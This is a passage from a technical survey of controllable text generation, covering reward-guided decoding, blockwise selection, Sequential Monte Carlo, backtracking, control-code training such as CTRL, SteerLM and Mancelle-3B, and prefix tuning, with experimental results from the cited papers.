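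Guidance can also fail when its estimates lag one token behind the text. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model writes random bits, and the target distribution favours ones, so that 73 per cent of the bits should be 1. The estimate for each text is the true value of that text without its last bit. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.9, but it gives 0 and 1 the same score at every step, so the guidance has no effect and only half the bits are ones.

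These proofs concern distance from the target distribution, not fluency. In the example with delayed scores, control fails completely, but the text is exactly as fluent as the base model's. A string with 52 per cent a's is as readable as one with 50 per cent. Whether accumulated errors harm natural text depends on which tokens the estimate overrates. If it slightly overrates "wonderful", a long text will probably become monotonous, and if it overrates full stops, the sentences will be too short. This inference from the proofs is plausible but unproven.

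### Reward models trained only on complete texts

A different problem arises when the scores come from a reward model trained only on complete texts. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, raising the score of the response people preferred relative to the other. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model can meet this objective perfectly and still give unfinished texts any scores at all, because the objective never involves those scores. If the model gave every unfinished text a score of zero, for instance, a program guided by it would write exactly like the base model until the last token. More training pairs usually reduce ordinary estimation errors, but they would not remove this problem.

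The theorem shows what can happen, but real networks do better. Rashid and colleagues tested ARGS, an earlier method that applies a reward model for complete texts at every token. They used it to guide GPT-2 Large in summarising Reddit posts, and a separate reward model scored the summaries. The average score rose from −0.11 without guidance to 1.57 with ARGS, so the scores for unfinished texts must have contained useful information.

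Rashid and colleagues' own method, PARGS, also trains the reward model on unfinished texts. It cuts both responses in a pair to the same length and treats the beginning of the preferred response as the better one. This raised the average score for summaries to 2.36. On dialogue with Llama 2 7B, PARGS scored −0.88 and ARGS scored −0.97, a difference within the margin of error. PARGS gives unfinished texts meaningful scores, but Rashid and colleagues also show that its output does not follow the target distribution for complete texts.

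### What Reward-Augmented Decoding and Controlled Decoding train

Two methods from 2023 also train their scorers on unfinished text. For *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD), Deng and Raffel (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to predict a text's label after every token. The labels are between 0 and 1 and measure attributes such as the toxicity of online comments. The squared error at position t has weight t, so in a 20-token text the last prediction counts 20 times as much as the first. This makes sense because the first word of a comment reveals little about its toxicity.

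RAD then scores the base model's k most probable next tokens and adds β times each score to the token's logit, where β is the control strength. No token can gain more than a factor of e^β over another, which limits the damage from a bad score. But even with perfect scores, this rule does not give the target distribution. If one token leads to the attribute 2 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, exact guidance doubles the first token's probability relative to the second. With β = 1, RAD raises it by only 1 per cent. RAD therefore steers weakly when the attribute is still unlikely.

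In tests on GPT-2 Large, RAD had a better trade-off between toxicity and perplexity than GeDi, DExperts and the other methods that reweight tokens. It also did best of these methods on sentiment, but that result is less certain because its reward model and the classifier that scored the output were both trained on the same set of film reviews.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train an estimate of the average reward that the base model's completions will receive. They do this in two ways:

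- CD-FUDGE generates complete texts with the base model and trains the estimate at every position to match the final reward.
- CD-Q trains the estimate for an unfinished text to match its own average after one more token, using the base model's probabilities for that token. Only at the end of a text does it use the actual reward.

CD-Q can learn from texts that the base model did not write. Its training objective is also very close to the consistency condition, which might make errors accumulate less, though training achieves consistency only approximately.

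Like RAD, Controlled Decoding adds a multiple of its reward estimate to each logit. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is optimal for an objective that weighs expected reward against divergence from the base model at each token. They note that this objective is more restrictive than one for whole texts, and the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the reward is log p(a|x) and its multiplier is 1. Half the completions of one opening have an attribute score of 0.9 and half have 0.1, while every completion of another opening has 0.4. The average scores are 0.5 and 0.4, so exact guidance favours the first opening. Controlled Decoding averages the logarithms of the scores instead, which gives the openings weights of 0.3 and 0.4, so it favours the second.

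Both methods require extra computation at every token to run a scorer. Deng and Raffel calculate that RAD multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.4 with GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, because the scorer stays small. RAD also stores the scorer's hidden states for the earlier text, so the scorer processes only one new token for each candidate.

### Choosing among blocks of text

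A program can rely less on scores for unfinished text by using them less often. In the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, the base model generates K continuations of M tokens each. The program keeps the one with the highest estimated value and repeats from there. Because the base model generates each block without interference, this method cannot force an unsuitable word into the middle of a phrase.

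Blocks can also end where the scores are more reliable. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, guided models that describe images. They compared candidates only at the ends of sentences, because a reward model may give a good text a low score just for stopping mid-word. With 30 candidates per sentence, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture fell from 15.1 to 4.5 per cent, but the share of objects in the picture that the descriptions covered also fell, from 81.3 to 76.0 per cent.

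The main drawback is the extra computation, since the model generates K times as much text as it keeps. Choosing the best of K complete texts takes the same computation and needs no scores for unfinished text, but it may need a much larger K. Mudgal and colleagues reached the same reward with up to ten times fewer candidates by choosing blocks. Still, choosing among complete texts is hard to beat when enough computation is available. In the dialogue experiment by Rashid and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked the best of ten complete responses above PARGS's response in 53 per cent of cases and below it in 36 per cent. The nine extra responses took much more computation than PARGS, which added about half the computation needed for a single response. On summaries, GPT-4 ranked PARGS higher in 55 per cent of cases.

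Selecting more often can move the text further from the base model. Each choice among K candidates adds at most log K − (K − 1)/K to the KL divergence. With eight candidates, the limit is 1.7 bits for one choice among complete 100-token texts, but 17 bits for ten choices among blocks of ten tokens. Always taking the highest estimate can also produce the same text repeatedly.

Rohatgi and colleagues measured this loss of variety with a small model that completes strings of brackets. They gave it an opening with only round brackets, which were uncommon in its training data, and trained a value estimate for that opening. They generated 3,000 completions with each method. A step is one token written or erased, including tokens in rejected blocks.

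| Method | Steps per text | Correct | Different correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 32, one token at a time | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| Best of 32, blocks of 8 tokens | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| Backtracking (VGB) | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |

The best of 32 single tokens was usually correct, but all the correct texts were identical. Longer blocks preserved more variety.

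### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps many unfinished texts at once and corrects the proportions between them. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models. A typical version repeats three steps:

1. It adds a token to each text, using the guided probabilities.
2. It gives each text a weight that corrects for errors in the guidance.
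3. It draws a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, so texts with high weights may be copied and texts with low weights may disappear.

In the three-letter example, each weight is the average estimate after one more letter divided by the estimate for the current text. The weight is 1.05/1.10, or 0.95, for a text ending in a, and 1.05 for a text ending in b. Token-by-token guidance chose a 10 per cent more often than b, and the 10 per cent higher weight for texts ending in b offsets this. With a final correction based on the true attribute score, the remaining texts approach the target distribution as their number grows.

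Lew and colleagues estimate that the approach takes about as much computation as beam search, which also extends several texts in parallel. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to constraints on both form and meaning, without training a value function. With few texts, repeated copying can leave only texts that share the same beginning, which the usual procedure cannot go back and change. Rohatgi and colleagues note that these methods typically lack guarantees when computation is limited.

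### Backtracking

VGB, the method of Rohatgi and colleagues, works on one text and at each step either adds a token or deletes the last one. The weight for adding a token is the base model's probability for that token multiplied by the estimated value of the extended text. The weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current text.

A higher estimate for the current text makes VGB more likely to delete the last token, but good text usually has good continuations, so the weights for adding tokens rise as well. The chance of deletion therefore depends on how high the current estimate is compared with the estimates one token later. In the three-letter example, VGB deletes a final a 51 per cent of the time and a final b 49 per cent, which offsets the bias towards a. When the estimate is one bit late, VGB deletes a final 0 with probability 0.65 and a final 1 with probability 0.41, so the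 late score helps to remove a bad bit even though it is useless for choosing one.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distribution of VGB's finished texts can come as close to the target as desired if all the estimates are within a constant factor of the true values and the program can check the true score of a finished text. The number of steps grows with the cube of the text's length, or with its square in an improved version, while ordinary generation needs only one step per token. The proof does not fully cover their practical version because it stops as soon as it finishes a text.

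An experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, suggests that accumulated errors also matter outside tasks with invented alphabets. The model wrote short test cases for a Python function, with a trained value estimate and a final check that every test case was valid. Token-by-token guidance distorted the distribution of lengths more than VGB did, with an error of 92.2 against 69.8. The two methods were about equal in the variety of test cases and the types of data they contained.

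The most direct evidence on fluency comes from a task with a much cruder estimate. The same model had to write a one-sentence story of 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed unaided in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The estimate only checked whether an "e" had already appeared and assumed a fixed risk for each remaining token, so token-by-token guidance with this estimate forbids tokens containing "e". One of its texts included the misspelling "hamburgars", which has no "e". The program could also get stuck when nearly all the likely next tokens contained an "e", and one 16-token text took 148,251 steps.

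Rohatgi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare 1,000 pairs of texts for coherence. It preferred VGB's texts more often over a broad range of assumed risks. This advantage grew between 8 and 16 tokens but was about the same at 32. A larger Qwen model also gave VGB's texts higher average log-probabilities, by a margin that tended to grow with length. These results show that backtracking can make constrained text more coherent, but they come from one prompt and a small model. They also do not isolate the effect of small errors adding up, because an estimate that ignores how hard it will be to finish a sentence without "e" can be badly wrong at a single step.

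## Training a model on control codes

The methods so far leave the language model's weights unchanged and add the attribute from outside, so errors in the outside signal end up in the text. The alternative is to include the attribute in the model's input during training. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann et al., 2019) did this with a model of 1.63 billion parameters, the largest publicly released at the time.

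### How CTRL works

Keskar and colleagues collected 140 GB of text from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, news sites, Amazon reviews, 45 Reddit forums and other sources. Each source has a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Books", "Reviews" or "Horror", and there are more than 50 codes. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the start of each one. The source served as the label, so nobody had to annotate the texts.

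Training is ordinary next-token prediction with the code c as part of the context. It minimises

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, c)

The network processes a control code like any other token, so later tokens can attend to it. To generate text, the user supplies a code and, optionally, some opening text. With the code "Horror" and the opening "A knife", CTRL wrote about a scream and a weeping spider. With the code "Reviews" and the same opening, it wrote that the knife did its job well and added a rating of 4.0.

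Some codes combine with a second one. "Reviews" followed by a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, while a rating of 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. For general web pages, the page's address follows the code, and users can invent addresses. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the date. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

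### Why the text stays fluent

If training succeeds completely, p(x|c) is the distribution of real texts from source c. By Bayes' rule, this is also the target distribution for the attribute "comes from source c", with the whole training mixture as the base distribution. The program samples from it directly, without multiplying in a discriminator score or using an exponent that could magnify a small error. A model with a code for positive reviews would rarely write "The painting good", because people who write positive reviews rarely do. Dathathri and colleagues, who developed PPLM as an alternative, attribute CTRL's high quality to training directly on p(x|a).

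Without an exponent, CTRL also has no setting for control strength. A user who wants more positive text can choose a higher rating, up to 5.0, but cannot push the sentiment beyond what the training data contain.

Even with control codes, CTRL can fall into repetitive loops, like other language models, when the program always picks the most probable token. Keskar and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of tokens that had already appeared, dividing them by about 1.2. This correction is applied during generation to improve fluency, not to control the attribute.

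### What else a code brings

CTRL's codes stand for sources, and a source has many properties besides the one a user wants. A five-star review is positive, but it is also about a product, is usually written in the first person, and often includes a rating line. Someone who wants a cheerful description of a painting may get a customer's opinion of it. The film-review models in the GeDi experiments had the same problem when used to generate text directly.

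CTRL's "Translation" code reproduces a flaw in its training data. The data consisted of single translated lines in random order, so the lines CTRL generates with this code do not form a coherent text. Keskar and colleagues got better results by combining the "Diet" code, which stands for a Reddit forum about dieting, with a prompt in the English–German translation format. The model then alternated between the two languages while staying on the subject of losing weight.

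Such combinations extend what the codes can do, but the list of codes is fixed before training. When Dathathri and colleagues compared CTRL with PPLM, two of their seven topics had no matching code, and for sentiment they had to use "Reviews" with a rating. PPLM needed only a word list for a new topic.

Adding a code to a trained model requires more training, but not from scratch. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (2020) trained CTRL further to write arguments, using new codes that could be several tokens long. The first argument after a code was usually just a very short phrase, apparently because the model tended to work the code into the opening words.

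### When the context contradicts the code

As the first section explained, a model without codes averages over the kinds of text it might be continuing. Castillo and colleagues write this average as

p(xₜ | context) = Σ_f p(xₜ | context, f) · p(f | context)

Here f is the kind of text, and p(f | context) is how probable each kind is given the words so far. These probabilities can shift quickly. Suppose a text is initially equally likely to be a horror story or a product review, and each word is twice as probable in a horror story. After five words, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of a horror story, so the model predicts the sixth almost as if the text were certain to be one. Whoever writes the opening text therefore largely decides what follows.

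CTRL can estimate p(f | context) explicitly. Keskar and colleagues computed the probability of a sentence under each code and applied Bayes' rule, treating all codes as equally common. For "Global warming is a lie." the most probable code was the one for a forum for unpopular opinions. Without the full stop, it was the one for a forum for simple explanations.

When the user supplies a code, f is known and p(f | context) drops out of the formula. But the context remains in p(xₜ | context, f) and can still outweigh the code, which is sometimes what the user wants. Keskar and colleagues gave CTRL the "Politics" code, which stands for a Reddit forum, and a title that began in French, a combination that did not occur in training. The model took its subject from the code but kept the language of the title, complaining in French about US immigration policy and adding a made-up link to the forum.

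A model may also neglect the code because it gains little from using it in training. Ordinary documents are consistent, so after a few sentences the text itself nearly always reveals its source. Castillo and colleagues prove that the most a model can gain by using a signal F, measured as the reduction in its average loss per token, is

I(Y; F | C) / L

C is the context, Y is the next L tokens, and I(Y; F | C) is the *conditional mutual information*, the information that the signal F adds about Y beyond what C provides. Over a whole text, the gain cannot exceed the information in F. Identifying one of 50 equally common sources takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, so the gain over a 256-token sequence averages at most about 0.02 bit per token. Most of it would come in the first few words.

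A network that ignored the code after the first sentence would thus have almost the same training loss as one that always used it. If a user combines the "Reviews" code with the opening of a horror story, nothing in training has taught the model to follow the code. This is an inference from the theorem, since Keskar and colleagues published sample texts but did not measure how often a conflicting opening overrides a code.

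### Codes for wanted and unwanted text

The code matters more if it can change within a document, because the model then cannot fully infer it from the earlier text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used an automatic scorer to rate every sentence in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" code before each one. Generation starts with the "good" code. Coding each sentence worked substantially better than using one code per document.

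They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with control codes. The classifier that scored the output had also labelled the training data, so some of this improvement may be specific to that classifier. The model with codes did slightly better than the ordinary model on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its texts were somewhat less varied as a group but hardly more repetitive individually.

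Discarding toxic documents before training would be simpler, but the model would then learn nothing from them. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering reduced unwanted text almost as well as control codes did, and on one task better. However, on two of their three tasks, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for program code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method.

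Codes were also more effective when used throughout training. On the personal-information task, the score for unwanted text was 0.0013 with codes from the start and 0.0018 with codes in only the second half of the training data. The context still had some influence even on the better model. When another language model searched for openings that would elicit unwanted text, the scores kept rising over all ten rounds of the search.

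### Graded labels in SteerLM

Two codes cannot express degrees, or several attributes at once. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used seven attributes, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, each with a value from 0 to 9. The method fine-tunes an existing base model in four steps:

1. A rating model learns from human ratings to predict the seven values for a prompt and response.
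2. The rating model labels several hundred thousand further conversations.
3. The base model learns to write each response from the prompt and the response's values.
4. The resulting model writes new responses with quality set to 9. The rating model rates them, and the model trains again on these responses with their actual ratings.

The last step turns failed responses into useful examples. If a response was supposed to have a quality of 9 but the rating model gives it 6, it becomes an example of quality 6.

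Exact conditioning on an unrelated attribute does not improve fluency, as the first section explained, but conditioning on quality can, because SteerLM can be conditioned on the best part of its data. Dong and colleagues tested the 43-billion-parameter SteerLM on 80 questions with quality and helpfulness set to 9 and all other attributes set to 0. GPT-4 gave its answers a total of 655.75 points, compared with 629.25 for ChatGPT 3.5. This shows that the model gives good answers, but not that a humour setting of 7 produces humour of 7.

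*HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original training does not explicitly enforce this match between requested and actual values. It describes a revised method, SteerLM 2.0, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and then learns to bring its distribution closer to the one that Bayes' rule gives for the requested values. A rating model supplies the probabilities for Bayes' rule, much as a discriminator does in decoding-time control. But the rating model is used only during training, so its scores are not combined with the language model's probabilities during generation.

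Training on labels does not guarantee fluency. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the model it started from and had a very large perplexity. A model conditioned on written comments instead of numbers had a perplexity close to that of DPO, a standard method for training on preferences. This version differed from the original SteerLM in several ways, so the original may not have the same problem. The result does show that the argument for fluency depends on how well the model has learned the distribution of real text for each label. Unusual combinations of seven values are a likely weak point, since the training data contain few examples of them.

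### Web addresses in large-scale pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, again used documents' sources as control codes, mainly to make training more efficient. Their method, MeCo, puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90 per cent of training, then uses plain documents for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on a set of ten benchmarks as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

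The final phase is necessary because training does not require a model that always receives the source to learn p(f | context), the term in the mixture formula it needs when the source is missing. Gao and colleagues trained one model with web domains throughout and tested it without them. It scored 28.8 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 42.7 per cent for an ordinary model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a similar weakness in models trained with metadata on artificial grammars. They were worse than models trained without it at inferring the kind of text from a short context, but caught up when the context was longer.

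MeCo models still respond to web domains after the final phase. With en.wikipedia.org as the code, the 1.6-billion-parameter model's text was much less toxic than the ordinary model's. The code also reduced the ordinary model's toxicity, though by less. On common-sense questions, the MeCo model scored 60.9 per cent with the domain of a trivia site, 54.7 per cent with no domain and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented domains such as factquizmaster.com can also help, so users are not limited to the sources in the training data. However, a domain is a crude control. It can suggest a kind of website but not, for example, a cheerful tone in a legal text.

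### Mancelle-3B: a separate channel for control

In 2026, Castillo and colleagues presented Mancelle-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that addresses both the narrow range of control codes and their weak influence relative to the context.

Castillo and colleagues took their control codes from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down another model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match recognisable concepts. They started with 65,536 features of Google's Gemma 3 4B, used a language model to discard the unclear ones, and grouped and selected from the rest to get 844 control units. They then divided the training documents into segments of about 256 tokens and recorded which units were active in each. For each segment, the model being trained receives a random selection of up to 48 strongly active units and up to 48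 absent ones.

Such a signal can contain far more information than a single code. An average segment has about 12 active units, and choosing 12 out of 844 can convey up to 88 bits, compared with 5.6 bits for choosing one of 50 codes. The real figure is lower because related units tend to be active together.

A separate network, the encoder, processes the control units. The main network writes the text and reads the encoder's output through *cross-attention*, which is attention whose keys and values come from another network. The connection runs only one way, so the text cannot change the encoder's output. Cross-attention in Mancelle covers only the control units, so a longer text does not leave less attention for them, whereas in CTRL the code shares attention with hundreds of words in the same sequence.

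Castillo and colleagues also altered the training data to make the model rely on the units. They cut the documents at 15 per cent of the boundaries between segments and exchanged the continuations at random, so a passage about gardening might lead into one about tax law. Only the units help to predict what comes next there, so the model learns to follow them when they conflict with the earlier text. At these boundaries, the absent units include those that the original continuation would have activated most strongly. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, this splicing increased the effect of steering at maximum strength by 12.2 per cent without reducing fluency.

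When the user sets no control, the model predicts the units for the next segment from the text so far. This prediction is its own version of p(f | context), which the user can blend with other units. To find units for a new concept, a program either compares example texts with and without the concept or uses a small trained network to convert a one-sentence description into units. Neither method requires retraining Mancelle. Descriptions of what to avoid fail because the small network encodes the concept but not the negation.

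### How well Mancelle-3B works

Castillo and colleagues tested steering on 100 concepts held out of training, with ten unrelated instructions for each. A language-model judge scored every response from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. They mainly compared their model with Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its steering vector was the average difference between its hidden states on texts with and without the concept.

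| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, units from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B, units from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia, steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia, written prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia trained on steered replies, units listed in prompt | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Pythia trained on steered replies, written prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
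| Qwen2.5-3B, written prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |

The steering vector nearly matches Mancelle's concept score, but only at a strength that severely degrades the text. The table shows each method at the strength with its highest concept score, which is unfavourable to steering vectors. At its weakest setting above zero, the vector had a concept score of 0.50 and a harmonic mean of instruction and fluency of 1.01. Mancelle still did better at a similar level of control, with a concept score of 0.57 and a harmonic mean of 1.28.

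With the written prompt, Pythia had the opposite problem, producing fluent text with little of the concept, but further training largely solved it. Mancelle's fine-tuning data included 361,000 conversations in which another model had worked a random concept into its reply. When Castillo and colleagues trained Pythia on the same conversations, with the concept in the prompt, its concept score rose to 1.61, well above Mancelle's. The comparison favours this version of Pythia because its prompts had the same form in training and testing, but strong control evidently does not require a separate channel.

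The separate channel has a clearer advantage when other text works against the control. When Castillo and colleagues added text designed to remove the concept from the reply, Mancelle's control held up better than that of any comparably effective method, including both further-trained versions of Pythia. This protection applies to the model's text input. When an attacker could directly alter the hidden states, Mancelle's control weakened about as much as other methods' control did.

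Mancelle's overall quality is lower than that of Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba model that achieves similar control with a written prompt. The harmonic mean of instruction and fluency scores was 1.19 for Mancelle and 1.70 for Qwen. Steering explains little of this gap, since Mancelle scored only 1.33 without it. Qwen trained on more than 20 times as many tokens and did much better on general benchmarks. On one programming test, for example, it solved 69 per cent of the problems, compared with 14 per cent for Mancelle. The fluency scores probably understate the quality of Mancelle's text, because human raters gave an average of 1.5 to responses that the judge had rated 1.

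Castillo and colleagues trained a smaller Mancelle, with 400 million parameters, and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same documents, which separates the effect of the design from that of the training data. Mancelle reached a concept score of 1.51 and a fluency of 0.85, against 0.76 and 0.89 for the ordinary model with a written prompt. At this size, the stronger control came with hardly any loss of fluency but a clear loss of general ability, as Mancelle's combined score on general benchmarks was 0.15, against 0.22 for the ordinary model.

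Labelling the data also takes a lot of computing. It took 5 to 10 per cent of the computing for the three-billion-parameter model, and the share was this low only because the model was trained on the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. If all the text had been new, labelling would have taken about half as much computing as training.

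## Learned prompts and prefixes for a frozen model

Training CTRL and Mancelle to respond to control codes updated all their weights. Prompt learning keeps the language model frozen and trains only a short series of vectors that acts as the control signal. One copy of the model can then handle any number of attributes, with a small file of vectors for each.

*Prompt tuning* places these vectors at the model's input, where word embeddings normally go. The vectors can take any value, while a written prompt is limited to the embeddings of existing tokens. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trains a key and a value for every prefix position in every layer. This gives training more parameters to adjust than prompt tuning, in which the frozen model computes the upper layers' keys and values from the vectors below.

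GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each key and value has 1,024 numbers. A prefix of five positions therefore has 5 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 numbers, or about 246,000, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the model's 345 million weights. Five vectors at the input would have only 5,120 numbers.

To train a prefix for positive sentiment, a developer collects positive texts and minimises the ordinary language-model loss on them:

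−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, H)

During training, the gradient passes through every layer of the model but changes only the prefix, H. Li and Liang found that adjusting H directly made training unstable, so they trained a smaller table and a neural network that generated H from it, then kept only H. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the benefit to each position's key and value coming from a shared source, which lets training succeed with fewer examples.

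Unlike PPLM, a prefix needs no gradient steps during generation. Training a prefix is also less likely to harm fluency, because any change that makes real sentences less probable raises the loss, while PPLM's small classifier may not penalise such a change.

### What a prefix does in one attention head

Suppose an attention head is processing the last word of "The painting was", and gives "painting" 60 per cent of its attention, "was" 30 per cent and "The" 10 per cent. These shares come from a softmax over the tokens' scores, and a prefix adds its own terms to the sum that the softmax divides by. If Z_P is the total for the prefix positions and Z_C the total for the real tokens, the prefix gets the share

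λ = Z_P / (Z_P + Z_C)

and the head's output becomes

(1 − λ) · (output without the prefix) + λ · (weighted average of the prefix's values)

If λ is 0.2, the three words keep 48, 24 and 8 per cent of the attention, in the same ratios as before. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes that a prefix can only scale down a head's attention to all the real tokens by the same factor and add a term to the output, so it cannot change which real token the head attends to most.

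If the prefix has one position, the added vector always points in the same direction. This resembles a steering vector, except that the amount added depends on how strongly each token attends to the prefix, so *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) describes λ as a gate. A longer prefix could add different vectors in different contexts, but Petrov and colleagues found that real prefixes hardly do, because attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input.

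The fixed ratios hold only within one layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that prefixes in lower layers change the queries, keys and values in higher layers, and so can change what those layers attend to. Petrov and colleagues show that this indirect effect is still narrower than the effect of fine-tuning, which can change how any pair of tokens interacts.

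### What a prefix can get a frozen model to do

Learned vectors can make a model produce a wider range of outputs than real tokens can. When Petrov and colleagues placed each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens at the start of a text, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences without exhausting the possibilities.

A prefix can fail to teach a model a new skill even when full fine-tuning succeeds. In one experiment, a tiny transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order had to learn to sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy, but a prefix reached 0 per cent because the model's only attention head still attended to the smallest digits first. A second model, trained on four tasks including both kinds of sorting, performed one of them at random without a prefix. With a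 prefix, it performed the desired task at least 90 per cent of the time.

A larger version could also combine two of its skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93 per cent accuracy. On a task that required counting, a prefix reached only 1 per cent. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the weights, learned this counting task in a smaller model with 92 per cent accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0.

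A prefix therefore works mainly by selecting among things the model can already do. In the mixture formula of the previous section, it raises p(f | context) for one kind of text f, much as a few sentences of that kind would. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats prompting in general as conditioning a predictor of this type, and finds limits that only changing the weights can overcome. These limits should matter little for sentiment or common topics, since GPT-2 writes positive text and sports news without help. They are more likely to matter for a style that the base model has hardly seen.

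Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that fixed attention does not explain why prefixes perform poorly on newer, deeper models. They found that prefixes changed these models' attention patterns considerably but still performed badly. With one training example per class on an emotion-labelling task, Llama 2 7B reached 5.6 per cent accuracy with a prefix and 36.2 per cent with LoRA.

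They blame the competition for attention that λ describes. A long prefix draws attention away from the input, and a long input leaves little for the prefix. Their method takes the prefix out of the competition by adding a term to the head's ordinary output:

output = (output without the prefix) + φ(q) · M

Here q is the current token's query, φ is a simple fixed function and M is a trained matrix. Accuracy on the same task rose to 45.2 per cent. The experiments covered labelling, mathematics and human preferences, so they do not show how much the change would help with sentiment or style.

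### Why the ordinary loss gives weak control

*LiFi* (2024) describes prefix methods as efficient but lacking in control strength. One reason is that the prefix is trained to make the training texts more probable, and learning the attribute usually contributes only a small part of that increase.

Suppose one in a thousand of the base model's texts is a film review, and half of these reviews are positive. By the formula in the first section, restricting the model to film reviews reduces the loss by log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits per text, and restricting it further to positive reviews reduces the loss by 1 more bit. A prefix that makes the model write film reviews, whether positive or not, therefore achieves about ten elevenths of the possible reduction.

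*Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports this with prefixes trained on IMDb film reviews. A news-topic classifier labels up to 98 per cent of these reviews as science and technology, so the label can roughly indicate that a text resembles the training data. Texts generated with a plain sentiment prefix scored 90.6 out of 100 for this unwanted topic and 71.9 for the desired sentiment. DExperts scored 76.5 for the topic and 82.0 for the sentiment. After the neutral opening "The last time", the model with the plain prefix generated text about seeing a film as a child.

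Copying a narrow set of texts can also reduce variety, although the evidence is mixed. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, controlled sentiment, topic and toxicity together. Two versions of a prefix method averaged 39.9 and 43.3 across distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3, well below PPLM's 62.0 and GeDi's 75.1. But Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DTPA*, report a distinct-3 of 0.82 for plain prefixes on sentiment alone, higher than GeDi's 0.74.

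### Separating the attribute from the training texts

*Contrastive prefixes*, which Qian and colleagues introduced in 2022, address the problem by training the prefixes for related attributes together. Bayes' rule supplies a suitable extra loss. For a positive text x, with prefixes H₊ and H₋ for the two sentiments, it is

−log [ p(x | H₊) / (p(x | H₊) + p(x | H₋)) ]

This loss falls only if the positive prefix makes the text more probable than the negative prefix does. Film vocabulary raises both probabilities, so its effect cancels, as it does in GeDi's scores. The ordinary loss is still needed for fluency, because a prefix could satisfy the comparison while making both kinds of text improbable.

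*Focused Prefix Tuning*, the method of Ma and colleagues, leaves the loss as it is and makes the comparison during generation. It trains a specific prefix on the positive texts and a general prefix on the whole dataset, positive and negative. The program runs the model once with each prefix and combines the two sets of logits:

logits = α · specific − (α − 1) · general

The experimenters first restricted the candidates to the top-p set of the specific prefix, a precaution they took from DExperts. In their sentiment results below, the middle column shows how far the score for the unwanted topic was from 50, which they treat as neutral.

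| | Desired sentiment | Unwanted topic, distance from 50 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 52.9 | 27.5 | 68.5 |
| Plain prefix | 71.9 | 40.6 | 21.8 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 78.7 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
| Focused Prefix Tuning | 80.3 | 34.8 | 20.5 |
| Focused, with contrastive prefixes | 89.0 | 34.7 | 22.7 |
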